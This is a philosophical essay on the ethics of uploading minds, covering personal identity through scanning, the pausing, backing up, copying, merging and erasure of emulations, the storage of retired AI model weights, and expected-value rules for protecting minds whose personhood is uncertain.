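Chalmers gives one argument that uploading kills a person and another that it doesn't. In the pessimistic argument, a scanner copied Dave's brain yesterday without harming it, so there are now two conscious beings, the original BioDave and the digital copy DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and that DigiDave is not Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. So a scan that destroys the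 brain kills Dave and leaves a digital twin.

The optimistic argument again starts from gradual replacement, in which silicon takes over 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. He is surely still Dave after the first month. If he stopped being Dave at some later step, then replacing 1 percent of a brain, or even a single neuron, could kill someone. That seems implausible, so after 100 months he is entirely silicon and still Dave. It seems he would also survive if engineers did the same work in hours, minutes or seconds. A scan that replaces the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, and it isn't obvious why he would survive every version except that one.

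The arguments can't both be right. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat copying that leaves the original intact as a split, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces every plank over the years is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one.

Other philosophers say that Dave survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. On this view, DigiDave would be Dave only if the scan destroyed the original brain, so DigiDave's identity would depend on what happened to someone else.

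Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is more confident that people could survive gradual replacement of their brains. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransporter's passenger survives, and 31 percent that the passenger dies. In a 2020 survey that asked about uploading itself, more philosophers favoured the view that the person dies than the view that the person survives.

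Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, thinks that neither bodily nor psychological continuity settles whether he will still be there after uploading. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror his experiences. You would see the flower on his table exactly as he sees it, but the experience would be yours. He calls whatever makes the difference a minimal self. Since nobody knows what it depends on, he thinks uploading would be a "shot in the dark". He would probably still advise a dying patient to try it, because she has nothing to lose.

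The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* avoids the word "self" because writers often use it without a clear meaning, and Gäb's minimal self is open to that complaint. He admits that he doesn't know how his own minimal self lasts from one day to the next. The technician therefore can't use Gäb's view to work out which actions would end an upload.

His advice to the dying patient shows why timing matters. The company in the story scanned the woman after her death, so the scan can't have killed her unless someone could still have revived her brain. If the company had sliced up the brain of a healthy woman of thirty with her consent, on the pessimistic view it would have killed her, and she would have lost perhaps fifty years of life.

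### Pauses and backups

The upload's survival is a separate matter from the woman's. Whether or not the upload is the woman, the technician can pause it, back it up or erase it. To apply the bodily view to software, we can treat the hardware that holds the upload as its body.

If a technician pauses an upload on Monday and restarts it on Tuesday, the upload survives on every view. It notices only that the date has changed. The technician may still have wronged it if he didn't ask first, just as it would be wrong to drug a healthy man so that he sleeps through his daughter's wedding.

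Suppose instead that he pauses it and nobody plans to start it again. Its data are intact, so it could still be restarted, and it did not die under any of the four views. But a permanent pause can be as bad for a mind as killing it, because the mind loses every year it would have had, just as it would if he had wiped the disk. Similarly, someone who put a healthy woman under anaesthetic and arranged for her never to wake could hardly defend himself by saying her heart was still beating.

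The technician should still pause the upload if the alternative is to erase it, because the brother may be able to pay the rent next year. The operator doesn't deserve the same credit if it could easily have kept the upload running and paused it only to avoid the word "killing".

If an operator erases an upload and loads its current backup onto another server, the operator has paused the upload and moved it. The upload continues from the moment it stopped. Bostrom and Shulman, who think that a person can survive as an emulation, also claim that "teleportation" from one computer to another can give a mind what it wants from survival, and that it need not be morally objectionable if the mind consents. It is hard to believe the hardware view's implication that the move kills the upload. Data centres shift running programs between machines to balance the load, so on that view an upload could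 die several times in an afternoon without it or anyone else noticing.

A backup protects a mind only if somebody will run it. If an operator erases the running upload and leaves the backup unused, that is the same as pausing the upload indefinitely.

Restoring an upload from a year-old backup raises a harder problem. The restored upload may have forgotten a new friend, a language it learned, and its decision to forgive its brother. This looks like amnesia, and nobody thinks that a concussed woman who loses a year of memories has died, but her brain carried on through that year. The restored upload starts from the state saved a year ago, so nothing the upload went through since then has affected it.

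On the psychological view, the erased upload and the restored one could be the same individual, if the chain of connections may run back to last summer and then forward again. If the chain may only run forward, the erased upload has no successor.

On Parfit's view, the size of the loss matters more than the choice between those two readings. McMahan's idea that ties to the future come in degrees gives a rough way to measure it, provided that ties can pass through a backup, which McMahan himself would deny. Let c be the strength of the erased mind's tie to the mind that carries on, from 0 to 1:

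loss = (1 − c) × good years left

If an upload with 40 good years left is restored from a year-old backup, and the restored version keeps 95 percent of the psychological ties, the loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 years. That is a serious injury but much less than death. The 95 percent is only an illustration, and it should be much lower if the lost year changed the upload's life.

### Erasing one of two copies

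Suppose the operator starts the same file on two servers and then erases one copy. On Parfit's view, how long he waits matters a great deal. After a minute, the erased copy loses one minute of memories, and the other copy continues everything else the erased one cared about. After a week, the erased copy loses a week of thoughts and perhaps a new plan. After ten years, the two may have different friends, jobs and politics. If only 40 percent of the ties between them remain, the formula gives a loss of 0.6 × 40 = 24 years.

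A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly 17 hours in a minute and about 19 years in a week. An operator who made a spare copy on Monday and deleted it on Friday could be ending somebody who had lived apart from the original for a decade.

But the formula leaves out whether the surviving mind would have lived anyway. A restored backup gets its next 40 years only because the operator restored it. If he erases one of two running copies, the other would have had its 40 years regardless, so he has removed 40 years of life from the world, even if he waited only a minute.

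How much this matters depends on whether a second life is worth as much as the first. Kent (2017) notes in *Replication Ethics* that Parfit recognized dividing would double the years to be lived, but still judged it about as good as ordinary survival. Kent is surprised that Parfit didn't explain why the extra years counted for so little.

Kent imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Engineers can scan her brain and run the rest of her life in a sealed simulation. They could run exactly the same life many times, or run one life each for many different people. Kent uses "replication futility" for the view that running Alice's life again adds nothing of value, and "replication inferiority" for the weaker view that it adds less than a different person's life would. He doubts that a small glitch in the repeat, such as a slightly different shade of red, could make it much more valuable.

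Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. That doesn't strictly contradict Kent, since a repeat of the same experience could exist and still add little value. But it is much harder to accept that repetition matters little when the experience is bad. If a thousand identical copies were in agony, switching off 999 of them would surely be an improvement.

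Kent's argument concerns whole lives that match from start to finish, so an operator could not use it to defend erasing a copy after one minute just because the two copies are still almost identical. Their lives match only in the past. If one would have moved to Oslo and the other would have stayed near the brother, the operator has ended a life that nobody else will live. Kent's argument would apply only if the copies would have gone on living the same life in identical sealed worlds.

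Erasing a copy against its will a minute after it was made seems to be a killing, though a less serious one than most, because the other copy will carry out all its plans. If the operator erases it after ten years, the other copy's existence is hardly any excuse.

### Rewriting, merging and outgrowing a mind

An operator can also end a mind while its server keeps running, by replacing the upload's memories and values with another person's, one block at a time. The hardware view implies that the upload has survived. Parfit's example of a repainted portrait supports the opposite conclusion. An artist who paints a self-portrait and then repaints it as a portrait of his father has destroyed the self-portrait, even though the canvas is the same.

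Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could gain a great deal by replacing a whole population of digital minds. An army that massacres a country's people also destroys its economy, but hackers who replaced the minds and left the machines running could take over the economy intact. A legal definition of killing that required deleted files or idle servers would not cover such an attack.

It is harder to judge whether partial rewriting kills a mind. The upload would not clearly be killed if it stopped caring about its brother but kept every memory of him, or if it forgot who he was but kept its affection. As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. This would catch many abuses, but a veto would end the altered version, which might by then want to continue. A saved version from long ago might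 also reject changes that the later mind had good reasons to make.

Merging turns two copies of a mind back into one. If the copies separated an hour ago and the merged mind remembers both hours, almost nothing is lost, and a copy facing erasure would have good reason to ask for a merger instead. After ten years apart, one copy may be devout and the other an atheist, and the merged mind can't be both. Whoever sets the proportions then decides how much of each copy survives, and taking 99 percent from one would be close to erasing the other. Even an equal merger leaves one future where there had been two, so it should require both copies' consent.

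Gradual enhancement can replace as much of a character as rewriting does. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives a complete overhaul if each stage has enough psychological continuity with the one before. But if a mind keeps 90 percent of its remaining psychological ties to its original self each year, only about half a percent (0.9⁵⁰) are left after 50 years. Almost all of the original character is then gone, even though the mind was largely continuous from each year to the next.

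A mind that enhances itself step by step probably hasn't been killed, even if little of its earlier character remains. A woman of 80 may share little with the girl she was at eight, but her parents didn't kill the girl by letting her grow up. Parfit's example of a butterfly, which was once an egg and then a caterpillar, shows how much one living thing can change. Enhancement differs from rewriting because the mind chooses each change for reasons it has at the time. An employer who imposed the same changes would be destroying the earlier character, and doing it gradually wouldn't excuse him.

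The table shows what each view implies, assuming that the upload's hardware counts as its body and that each backup is restored on a different machine.

| Case | Bodily view | Psychological view without branching | Parfit's view of what matters | Branching identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a day | Survives | Survives | Nothing important lost | Survives |
| Pause with no plan to resume | Not dead, but has no future unless restarted | Same | Everything lost unless restarted | Same as the bodily view |
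| Erasure with a current backup | Killed | Survives | Nothing important lost | Survives |
| Erasure with a year-old backup | Killed | Survives with amnesia or killed, depending on how the chain may run | A year lost, and some ties | Last year's version survives, but the branch since then ends |
| Erasing one of two copies after a minute | That copy killed | That copy killed | Very little lost | The original survives in the other copy, but one branch ends |
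| The same after a week | That copy killed | That copy killed | A little more lost | Same as after a minute |
| The same after ten years | That copy killed | That copy killed | Much or most lost | The branch that ends has a long life of its own |
| Overwriting all values and memories | Survives | Killed | Everything lost | Killed |
| Merging two copies | At most one survives | Neither clearly survives | Little lost soon after a split, much after ten years | Both continue in one mind |
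| Scan that destroys a living brain | Killed | Survives, if the upload is conscious | About as good as survival | Survives |
| Gradual enhancement until the old character is gone | Survives if the brain or hardware does | Survives | Little of what mattered remains | Survives |

The psychological view also implies, oddly, that copying a mind could end it. If a person can't continue in two places, the original upload ceased to exist when the operator started the second server, and two new individuals replaced it, even though both remember its past and carry on its plans. Kent quotes Parfit's reply that "two does not equal zero."

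### Copies made for one job

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of uploads in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected workers to make copies of themselves, which he called spurs, that would work on a task for a few hours and then end. He thought uploads would mostly regard the end of a spur as a loss of memory rather than a death.

A proposal by Bostrom and Shulman gives some support to this attitude. They imagine a digital inspector who searches a private computer, reports whether any crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the search to protect the owner's privacy. This seems as harmless as a sedated patient chatting during an operation and later remembering none of it. An engineer could get the same result by pausing the inspector, sending a copy to do the search, deleting the copy and restarting the original. It is hard to see why deleting the copy would be murder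 if discarding the memories is only forgetting.

Deleting a copy is less like forgetting if the original keeps running while the copy works, because there are then two minds with different experiences, and one of them is about to end. The comparison also weakens as the job gets longer. Deleting a copy after an afternoon's work erases only a few hours of experience, but a copy that spends three years on a bridge design may have become someone the original would hardly recognise. Small losses also add up. If a firm runs 1,000 copies for eight hours each and then deletes them, nobody will remember those 8,000 hours of experience, which equal about 11 months of continuous waking life.

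Suppose the upload agrees on Monday morning that a copy of itself will do the accounts and then cease to exist at six o'clock. Both minds remember agreeing. At half past five the copy says it has changed its mind.

The upload's consent on Monday doesn't permit the firm to delete a copy that objects, whether or not the copy is the same person as the upload that agreed. On branching identity, the firm can truthfully say that the copy agreed, because the copy is as much a continuation of that upload as the other one is. But people can't normally bind themselves in this way. A volunteer can leave a medical trial on the last day, and no decent court would enforce a man's agreement to be killed. If the copy is a new individual, somebody else made the agreement, and one person can't agree to another's death on their behalf.

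The agreement is still evidence of what the upload thought when it was calm and informed, and it may fairly bind the copy on smaller matters, such as giving back the upload's password. If the copy still agrees at six o'clock, Parfit's view supports letting it end. A firm could also offer to store the copy or merge it back into the original.

Consent may not be enough even if it lasts until the end. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent could be engineered, and also that if employers wanted unusually compliant workers, one such individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. For example, if one applicant in 10,000 didn't mind being ended every evening, an employer could fill every post with copies of that applicant. The copies would all have agreed sincerely, but the other 9,999 applicants would be left without jobs.

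Proposals to adapt human rights, such as the right to informed consent, to software are open to the objection that they keep a human notion of the individual who holds those rights. Evolution gave humans one body each and a strong wish to keep it alive. A mind that engineers had trained across thousands of copies might care about the copies' shared work and not at all about whether one particular run continued. It might be far more troubled by a change to the copies' shared values. If so, counting each deleted run as a murder would protect individual runs but not the values that mattered more to the mind.

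This objection is fair for minds that engineers design from scratch. Bostrom and Shulman partly allow for it by saying that what is good for an AI may differ greatly from what is good for a human, and that related copies might share rights and responsibilities. The objection is weaker for uploads, which begin with human attachments. The woman's upload asked to go on, and would probably not be comforted to hear that a similar program was running elsewhere.

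### Storing retired models

AI companies already face a version of the choice between erasing and storing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what counts as death for a digital being that can branch into diverging copies and be restored from stored weights, the numbers set during training that determine how an AI model responds.

Bostrom and Shulman recommended in 2023 that developers permanently store enough information to reconstruct their most advanced AIs. Ideally, a developer would save the full state of every running copy when it ended. If that cost too much, the developer could keep whatever would allow an exact reconstruction, such as the trained model, the random seeds and the users' keystrokes. They suggested that a storage budget of about 0.1 percent of the cost of running an AI might be reasonable.

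In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes sense if it matters whether a retired model is lost for good or only stopped. It doesn't show that the models have moral status, because Bostrom and Shulman list other reasons for storing models, such as historical records, repeatable research and safety work. It also doesn't show that a retired model survives in any sense that would matter to it, because a model that nobody runs is in the same position as an upload paused with no plan to resume.

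Storing weights also preserves less than Bostrom and Shulman's ideal. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once with the same weights, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. If the model as a whole is the individual, keeping the weights may be enough to bring it back. But if each conversation is a separate individual, the weights are closer to the file an operator uses to start an emulation, and keeping them doesn't preserve any of the minds whose conversations have already ended.

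## How to act when it is unclear whether a mind is protected

Anthropic can store a retired model without first finding out whether it has moral status. Other decisions are harder to postpone. Suppose the company that uploaded the woman had made an earlier attempt from the same scan, using software that mistraced many of her neurons. This faulty emulation still runs on an old server. It answers to her name and sometimes begs not to be switched off, but much of what it says makes no sense. The engineers think there is a 15 percent chance that it is a person and an 85 percent chance that it feels and thinks nothing. It costs $10 a month to run, and the company wants the server back.

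Anyone who builds emulations will probably produce many failures like this one. Discarding imperfect emulations while selecting the best model is one of the field's ethical problems, according to a draft paper by Koene (2025).

### A test that can only clear

*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a test that returns either "certainly not a person" or "unknown", and must never return the first result for a person. A careful mushroom picker follows a similar rule when she eats only the mushrooms she can identify as safe and throws away the rest, including many harmless ones. Engineers could use several such tests together, since one result of "certainly not a person" would be enough to show that a mind is not a person.

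Yudkowsky wanted the test for a problem that could arise without anyone intending it. An AI might need detailed models of people to predict them as well as astronomers predict the planets. If someone asked the most accurate model of a man whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reasons the man would. Yudkowsky thought such a model could be a person, though not necessarily the same person as the man. He therefore worried that an AI might kill people when it compared trillions of models and discarded those that made wrong predictions.

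Suppose the operator uses an AI to predict whether the brother will pay the rent. The AI runs 10,000 versions of him with slightly different tempers and savings, compares their behavior with what he did last year, and deletes all but the best match. Nobody has died if each version is just a row of numbers about his income, but if each is detailed enough to worry about his sister, the operator may have killed 9,999 people.

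In Popular Science's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Sandberg considers whether a simulation of health care policy could develop sentient life by accident. He thinks this is less likely than somebody creating it on purpose, but he wouldn't be surprised if it were possible in principle.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI might create people while modelling its own programmers, even if a more advanced AI would be clever enough to avoid doing so. His reason is that nobody knows how simple a mind can be and still feel something.

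A useful test has to clear most of the ordinary programs that people want to run and delete, so a test that always returned "unknown" would be useless even though it would never be wrong. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested clearing any program that never feeds its results back into itself, on the theory that consciousness is a repeating process. This rule is safe only if his theory is true, and by his own account it would permit just one or two matrix multiplications, a tiny part of what an AI does.

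Other theories of consciousness would clear different programs as not conscious. Schwitzgebel (2023) notes in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that influential theories range from those on which dogs may not be conscious to panpsychism, on which even fundamental particles are. A test that satisfied all of them would clear nothing. Yudkowsky pointed out that the test doesn't require a complete theory, only enough of one to know what certainly isn't conscious, but he suspected that in practice people can't get that far without resolving the rest of their confusion.

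A modest test may still be possible, because it wouldn't have to find the exact point at which a model stops being a possible person. There might be no such point if someone removed detail from the model of the brother one neuron at a time. The test could rule out the row of numbers about his income as a possible person and return "unknown" for anything more like a brain.

Even a good test would leave a lot undecided. An emulated mouse is not a person, so the test could rightly allow its deletion even though the mouse may feel pain. For the faulty emulation, the result would be "unknown", and the company would still have to decide what to do with the server.

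### Rules for the unknown cases

One evening, as Sandberg turned off his office computer, he realised he was also deleting a neural network. He says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he quickly decided it was simpler than the bacteria he was treading on, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, nobody should pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) discuss a similar precaution for brain organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

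The faulty emulation was copied from a human being, so by Sandberg's rule the company may not erase it, just as a hospital may not kill a confused patient. But in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he foresees large numbers of emulation "patients" that need significant resources and have no realistic chance of a cure.

The rule is easy to apply because it requires no probabilities and no theory of consciousness. But someone has to decide how accurate a model must be to count as an emulation. If the software had traced only a hundredth of the woman's neural wiring correctly, it would be strange to treat the result as a human being. The rule also doesn't cover a planner that engineers wrote from scratch, since it wasn't copied from a brain.

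In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that people should take precautions when the evidence shows a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, whatever its origin, and it would be irresponsible to ignore that possibility. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he wants panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, to judge what is proportionate. A panel might require the company to look for signs of distress in the faulty emulation and to take outside advice before erasing it, but not to pay for its electricity indefinitely.

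Birch is mainly concerned with suffering, but a precaution against suffering can be the opposite of a precaution against killing. Wiping the server would end the faulty emulation's pain if that is why it begs, but would kill it if it begs because it is a person who wants to live. A panel would have to consider both possibilities.

Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, and that one in a thousand is enough. Bradley and Saad also use a non-negligible chance as their threshold, but a chance of being a moral patient rather than of being sentient. A threshold determines only whether a being counts, not how much. One option for deciding how much, which Sebo set out in 2018, is to multiply the chance that the being matters by the weight its interests would have if it did. If the faulty emulation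 has a 15 percent chance of mattering as much as a human, its interests get 15 percent of the weight of a human's.

This weight guides action under uncertainty. It doesn't mean that the emulation has 15 percent of a human's moral status. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* similarly distinguishes systems that deserve consideration as a precaution from systems that in fact matter.

### Putting numbers on the doubt

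Let p be the chance that a mind is a person, V the wrong of killing it if it is one, and c the cost of preserving it. The company should preserve the mind when

p × V > c

To compare the two sides, we can express both in dollars. American regulators value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, so we set V at $10 million. Running the faulty emulation for 50 years at $10 a month would cost $6,000. With p at 15 percent, p × V is $1.5 million, or 250 times that cost. The company should keep the emulation unless the chance that it is a person is below 0.06 percent, the point at which p × V equals the $6,000 cost.

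Schwitzgebel makes the same point with a die. Suppose you can watch some films if you roll it, but somebody nearby dies if it lands on 1. He thinks deleting a system with a 15 percent chance of being a person, to save the price of a streaming subscription, would be as bad as rolling the die.

The value of V is disputable. Regulators' figures reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks, not how wrong it is to kill someone, and a follower of Kant would refuse to put a price on a person. But even if V were only $100,000, p × V would be $15,000, and the company should still preserve the emulation.

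Suppose an employee makes a million copies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with enough hardware can reproduce software exactly and very quickly. If the copies were a minute old, on Parfit's view the company could erase all but one with very little loss. But if they had run separately for years, erasing each one would be a separate killing.

| Case | p × V | c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
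| One mind, p = 15% | $1.5 million | $6,000 | Preserve |
| A million copies, p = 15% | $1.5 trillion | $6 billion | Preserve |
| One mind, p = one in a million | $10 | $6,000 | Erase |
| A million copies, p = one in a million | $10 million | $6 billion | Erase |

Making a million copies of a mind multiplies both sides of the comparison by a million, so it doesn't change the result, but it does change who can afford to comply. An employee with access to a mind's file could leave the company with a bill of $6 billion by copying it.

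The rule is harder to accept when one decision affects every copy and the loss required to save them doesn't grow with their number. Suppose a flood threatens both the data centre that holds the million copies and a village of 1,000 people, and rescuers can save only one of them. At 15 percent each, the copies count as 150,000 people, so under this rule the rescuers should let the villagers drown.

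But the copies all run the same kind of program, so either all of them are persons or none is. If the rescuers save the data centre, there is an 85 percent chance that 1,000 villagers will die without any person being saved. If the data centre instead held a million minds whose chances of being persons were independent, the rescuers could be almost certain of saving about 150,000 people. The rule treats the two cases alike, though many people would save the independent minds and not the copies. Saving the village also carries a risk, a 15 percent chance of letting a million people die.

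Very small probabilities make this worse. If p is one in a million, the million copies count as one person and the village is saved. If somebody makes two billion copies, they count as 2,000 people and the village drowns, even though the odds are still 999,999 to 1 against anyone being in the data centre. With enough copies, even the smallest chance could outweigh a city. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that, by such reasoning, one might as well consider the chance that rocks are conscious.

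Ignoring any chance of consciousness below 0.1 percent would require more precise estimates than anyone can make. A million copies with a 0.11 percent chance each would count as 1,100 people and outweigh the village, while a million with a 0.09 percent chance each would count as nobody.

It is better to require some positive evidence before giving a being any weight. This answers the objection that rocks would count too, because an emulation shares much of a brain's organisation and a rock doesn't. But enough emulations could still outweigh a village of people. Weighing minds by the chance that they are protected seems trustworthy when preserving one takes money or disk space, and much less so when people would die and somebody can make more copies at will.

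### Protecting too little or too much

The faulty emulation has what Schwitzgebel calls debatable personhood, because one could reasonably think either that it is a person or that it falls far short of one. He argues that such beings create a "full rights dilemma", since people who deny them full rights may be enslaving and killing persons, while people who grant those rights may sacrifice human beings for machines that feel nothing.

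Schwitzgebel imagines a fire with five humans in one room and six robots of debatable personhood in another. Anyone who treats the robots as equals has to save them and let the humans die. Equal rights would also give the robots votes and make it much harder to switch off a dangerous one. Even a safety test could wrong an AI if engineers placed it in an artificial world that it took to be real. Schwitzgebel compares this to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set.

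Wrongly denying or granting a mind protection could be an enormous mistake. *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* warns that if people wrongly deny protection to billions or trillions of AIs, the suffering could exceed all that humans have caused in history. An Econlib (2016) article on Hanson's *The Age of Em* argues that if AIs feel nothing, giving up human welfare for their sake is "nonsense on stilts", and preferring a world with trillions of them and no humans could be the greatest moral error ever made.

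People are more likely to notice when they protect too much than when they protect too little. Families will protest if the firefighters leave five humans to die, but if the company erases a person, the only one who could complain is gone, and the engineers may never learn that they killed anybody. The company also has a reason to choose a low estimate of p, because it pays c.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that this kind of dependence is mainly a problem for institutions to solve. An emulation is extremely vulnerable if one party controls everything it needs and can withhold it at will. He prefers competing institutions to a single central one because an emulation is less vulnerable when many independent parties could supply what it needs. The company could, for instance, be required to offer the faulty emulation to the brother or a charity before erasing it.

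In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel looks for compromises between full rights and none. One is that society could give each being whose personhood is uncertain rights in proportion to its chance of being a person. A rescuer would then save one human rather than six beings that each have a 15 percent chance of being a person, but would save seven such beings rather than the human. Each of these beings might also get 15 percent of a vote.

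Giving partial rights to beings that might be persons works badly in practice. Suppose a thief normally pays a fine of six times what he stole. If he takes $100 from a being with 15 percent rights, his fine falls from $600 to $90, and he makes a $10 profit. Partial rights also fail as a compromise, because beings that really were persons would be badly oppressed, and beings that weren't could still outvote humans if there were enough of them.

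He thinks "patchy rights" might work better. Beings of doubtful status would have full rights in some areas and none in others. They could have full protection against murder but no right to vote or reproduce, and officials could pause them against their will through a formal process. This suits the faulty emulation fairly well, because the company couldn't erase it and the emulation couldn't demand a million copies of itself. But if the emulation is a person, patchy rights would still make it a second-class citizen.

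The amount of evidence required could also depend on the penalty. In California, killing a dog can bring up to three years in prison. A court should be very confident that a program is conscious before it imprisons an engineer for deleting it. But Schwitzgebel warns that a law with such a high standard would follow the most conservative theories of consciousness and could permit immense suffering if they were wrong. It seems reasonable to require less evidence for making a company keep the program's file than for sending someone to prison.

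### Those who think nobody is there

Some critics think precaution is misguided because a digital mind can't be conscious, or almost certainly isn't. Bekkers and Ciaunica hold that only living things can have experiences. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) reports that Anil Seth also thinks life is necessary for consciousness, and that Peter Godfrey-Smith argues experience may depend on brain-wide patterns of electrical activity that ordinary computers can't reproduce. Chomanski reports a concern from Eric Mandelbaum that, if consciousness depends on how neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form, an emulation would have to copy far finer detail than supporters of emulation expect.

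If one of these views is correct, the faulty emulation is not conscious, but an engineer who accepts one of them should still allow for being wrong. Suppose she is 95 percent sure that consciousness requires life, and thinks the emulation has a 15 percent chance of being conscious if it doesn't. Then p is 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75 percent, and p × V is $75,000, still far more than $6,000. To justify erasing the emulation by this calculation, she would have to be more than 99.6 percent sure that consciousness requires life, which is a lot of confidence to have in any theory of consciousness.

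Weighing by probability supports Bekkers and Ciaunica in the case where a begging AI and a premature baby need the only plug. Even an AI with a 15 percent chance of being a person would count for less than the baby, so the baby should get the plug. Their argument therefore works best against rules that treat every possible person as an actual one.

Because the company started the emulation, it has a responsibility for it that it doesn't have for a stranger. A sceptic could still argue that the $6,000 should instead save someone who is certainly a person, since the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities can save a child's life for roughly $5,000. The same argument would allow a hospital to let a patient die and spend the money on mosquito nets. The comparison is a better reason not to create minds whose status is unclear than to erase them afterwards.

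Butlin and Lappas take AI consciousness seriously, but they warn that efforts to protect AIs that are not moral patients could waste resources, slow useful innovation and even lead people to neglect human welfare.

### Pausing until someone knows more

The company can put off the decision by saving the faulty emulation to disk and freeing the server. If the emulation turns out to be a person, a later operator could restart it. Otherwise, the company has lost only some disk space.

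Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, supports easy precautions of this kind with a story about two pest exterminators. They have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be knocking. The other says that since it could just be the wind, they should stop wasting time and start. Bostrom thinks this would plainly be reckless. Checking the building takes so little effort that even a small chance of someone being inside would justify it. The same reasoning applies to servers, although a sceptic could object that people are often found in buildings and have never yet been found in servers.

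Suppose storage costs a thousandth as much as running the emulation, or $6 for 50 years. Then preserving it is worthwhile even if p is only one in a million, because p × V is $10. This assumes that somebody will restart it, since an endless pause takes away as much of its future as erasure would. If r is the chance that somebody will, the rule becomes

p × r × V > c

If p is 15 percent and r is only 1 percent, the left side is still $15,000. If r is zero, storage does not benefit the emulation. The company should therefore set a date for reviewing the case, or a condition such as the development of a better test for consciousness, and say who will pay for the restart.

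We may never have a better test for moral status. Schwitzgebel expects disputes about consciousness to last a long time, and says even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling which features give a being moral status. A company that promised to review a stored mind's case could shut down while the mind is still in storage.

Restarting the emulation may not be kind either. Sandberg points out in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* that an emulation could have rights but an existence not worth experiencing. He asks whether we should end its existence or store it indefinitely. If the faulty emulation is in constant distress, restarting it unchanged would restart the distress. Engineers might repair its wiring first, but extensive repairs could produce a different person.

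Storage is also a poor solution for the minds that worried Yudkowsky. Some readers of his essay proposed that the AI save its discarded models instead of deleting them. Another suggested keeping a complete record of the AI's inputs, since a fully deterministic program repeats the same states when given the same inputs. But an AI with trillions of models would have limited space, so it would have to identify which ones might be persons, which again requires the test that nobody has. Saving a model also would not undo anything it had suffered while running.

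Storage works best if somebody arranges it early. If the company had kept current backups in another city, the rescuers could have saved the village and let the data centre flood. The danger is that companies will be more willing to create minds of doubtful status because storing them seems cheap.

### Whether to build doubtful minds at all

Schwitzgebel's main advice is to avoid the dilemma. With the philosopher Mara Garza, he proposed the Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, which says developers should build only AIs that clearly are persons, and treat them as such, or AIs that clearly aren't. He admits that the policy could have serious drawbacks. If theories of consciousness remain in dispute, it might forbid some of the most advanced projects for a long time, and it would work only if every major company and government followed it.

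Bradley and Saad similarly think developers should delay creating systems like Emma until the ethical problems are resolved.

Thomas Metzinger went further in 2021 and called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. Butlin and Lappas disagree, because developers could create a conscious system by accident even without this research. Their example is the Perceiver, an AI system whose designers unintentionally included parts of a "global workspace", a structure that one leading theory links to consciousness. Research could help developers recognise such accidents and design useful systems that aren't conscious.

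They propose that research should aim mainly to prevent mistreatment. Organisations should build possibly conscious systems only when this would contribute significantly to that aim, and only with measures to limit suffering. They should proceed gradually, consult outside experts, and publish their findings, but withhold details that would help irresponsible people build such systems. They also shouldn't make overconfident statements, or train a chatbot to make them, for example by insisting that it couldn't possibly be conscious.

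An organisation that thinks it has accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. Butlin and Lappas also suggest learning from the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their pain. In an emulation project, that might mean perfecting the tracing software on worms and flies before running a human scan.

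These proposals focus on consciousness, so they could miss a planner that reasons but feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore want researchers to study whether AI systems are also acquiring Rawls's two moral powers. They think states and AI companies should decide deliberately whether to create artificial persons, instead of waiting to see what they have built.

For brain emulation, the excluded middle may be impossible to avoid. Engineers are unlikely to produce a faithful human upload on the first try, and each failed attempt could be a being like the faulty emulation. Practice on animals would reduce the number of failures, but an emulated human brain might still go wrong in ways that a mouse's didn't. Taken strictly, the policy could therefore forbid human uploading.

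The policy would also do nothing for the 9,999 versions of the brother. The operator who ran them wanted a credit check and had no idea he might be making minds.
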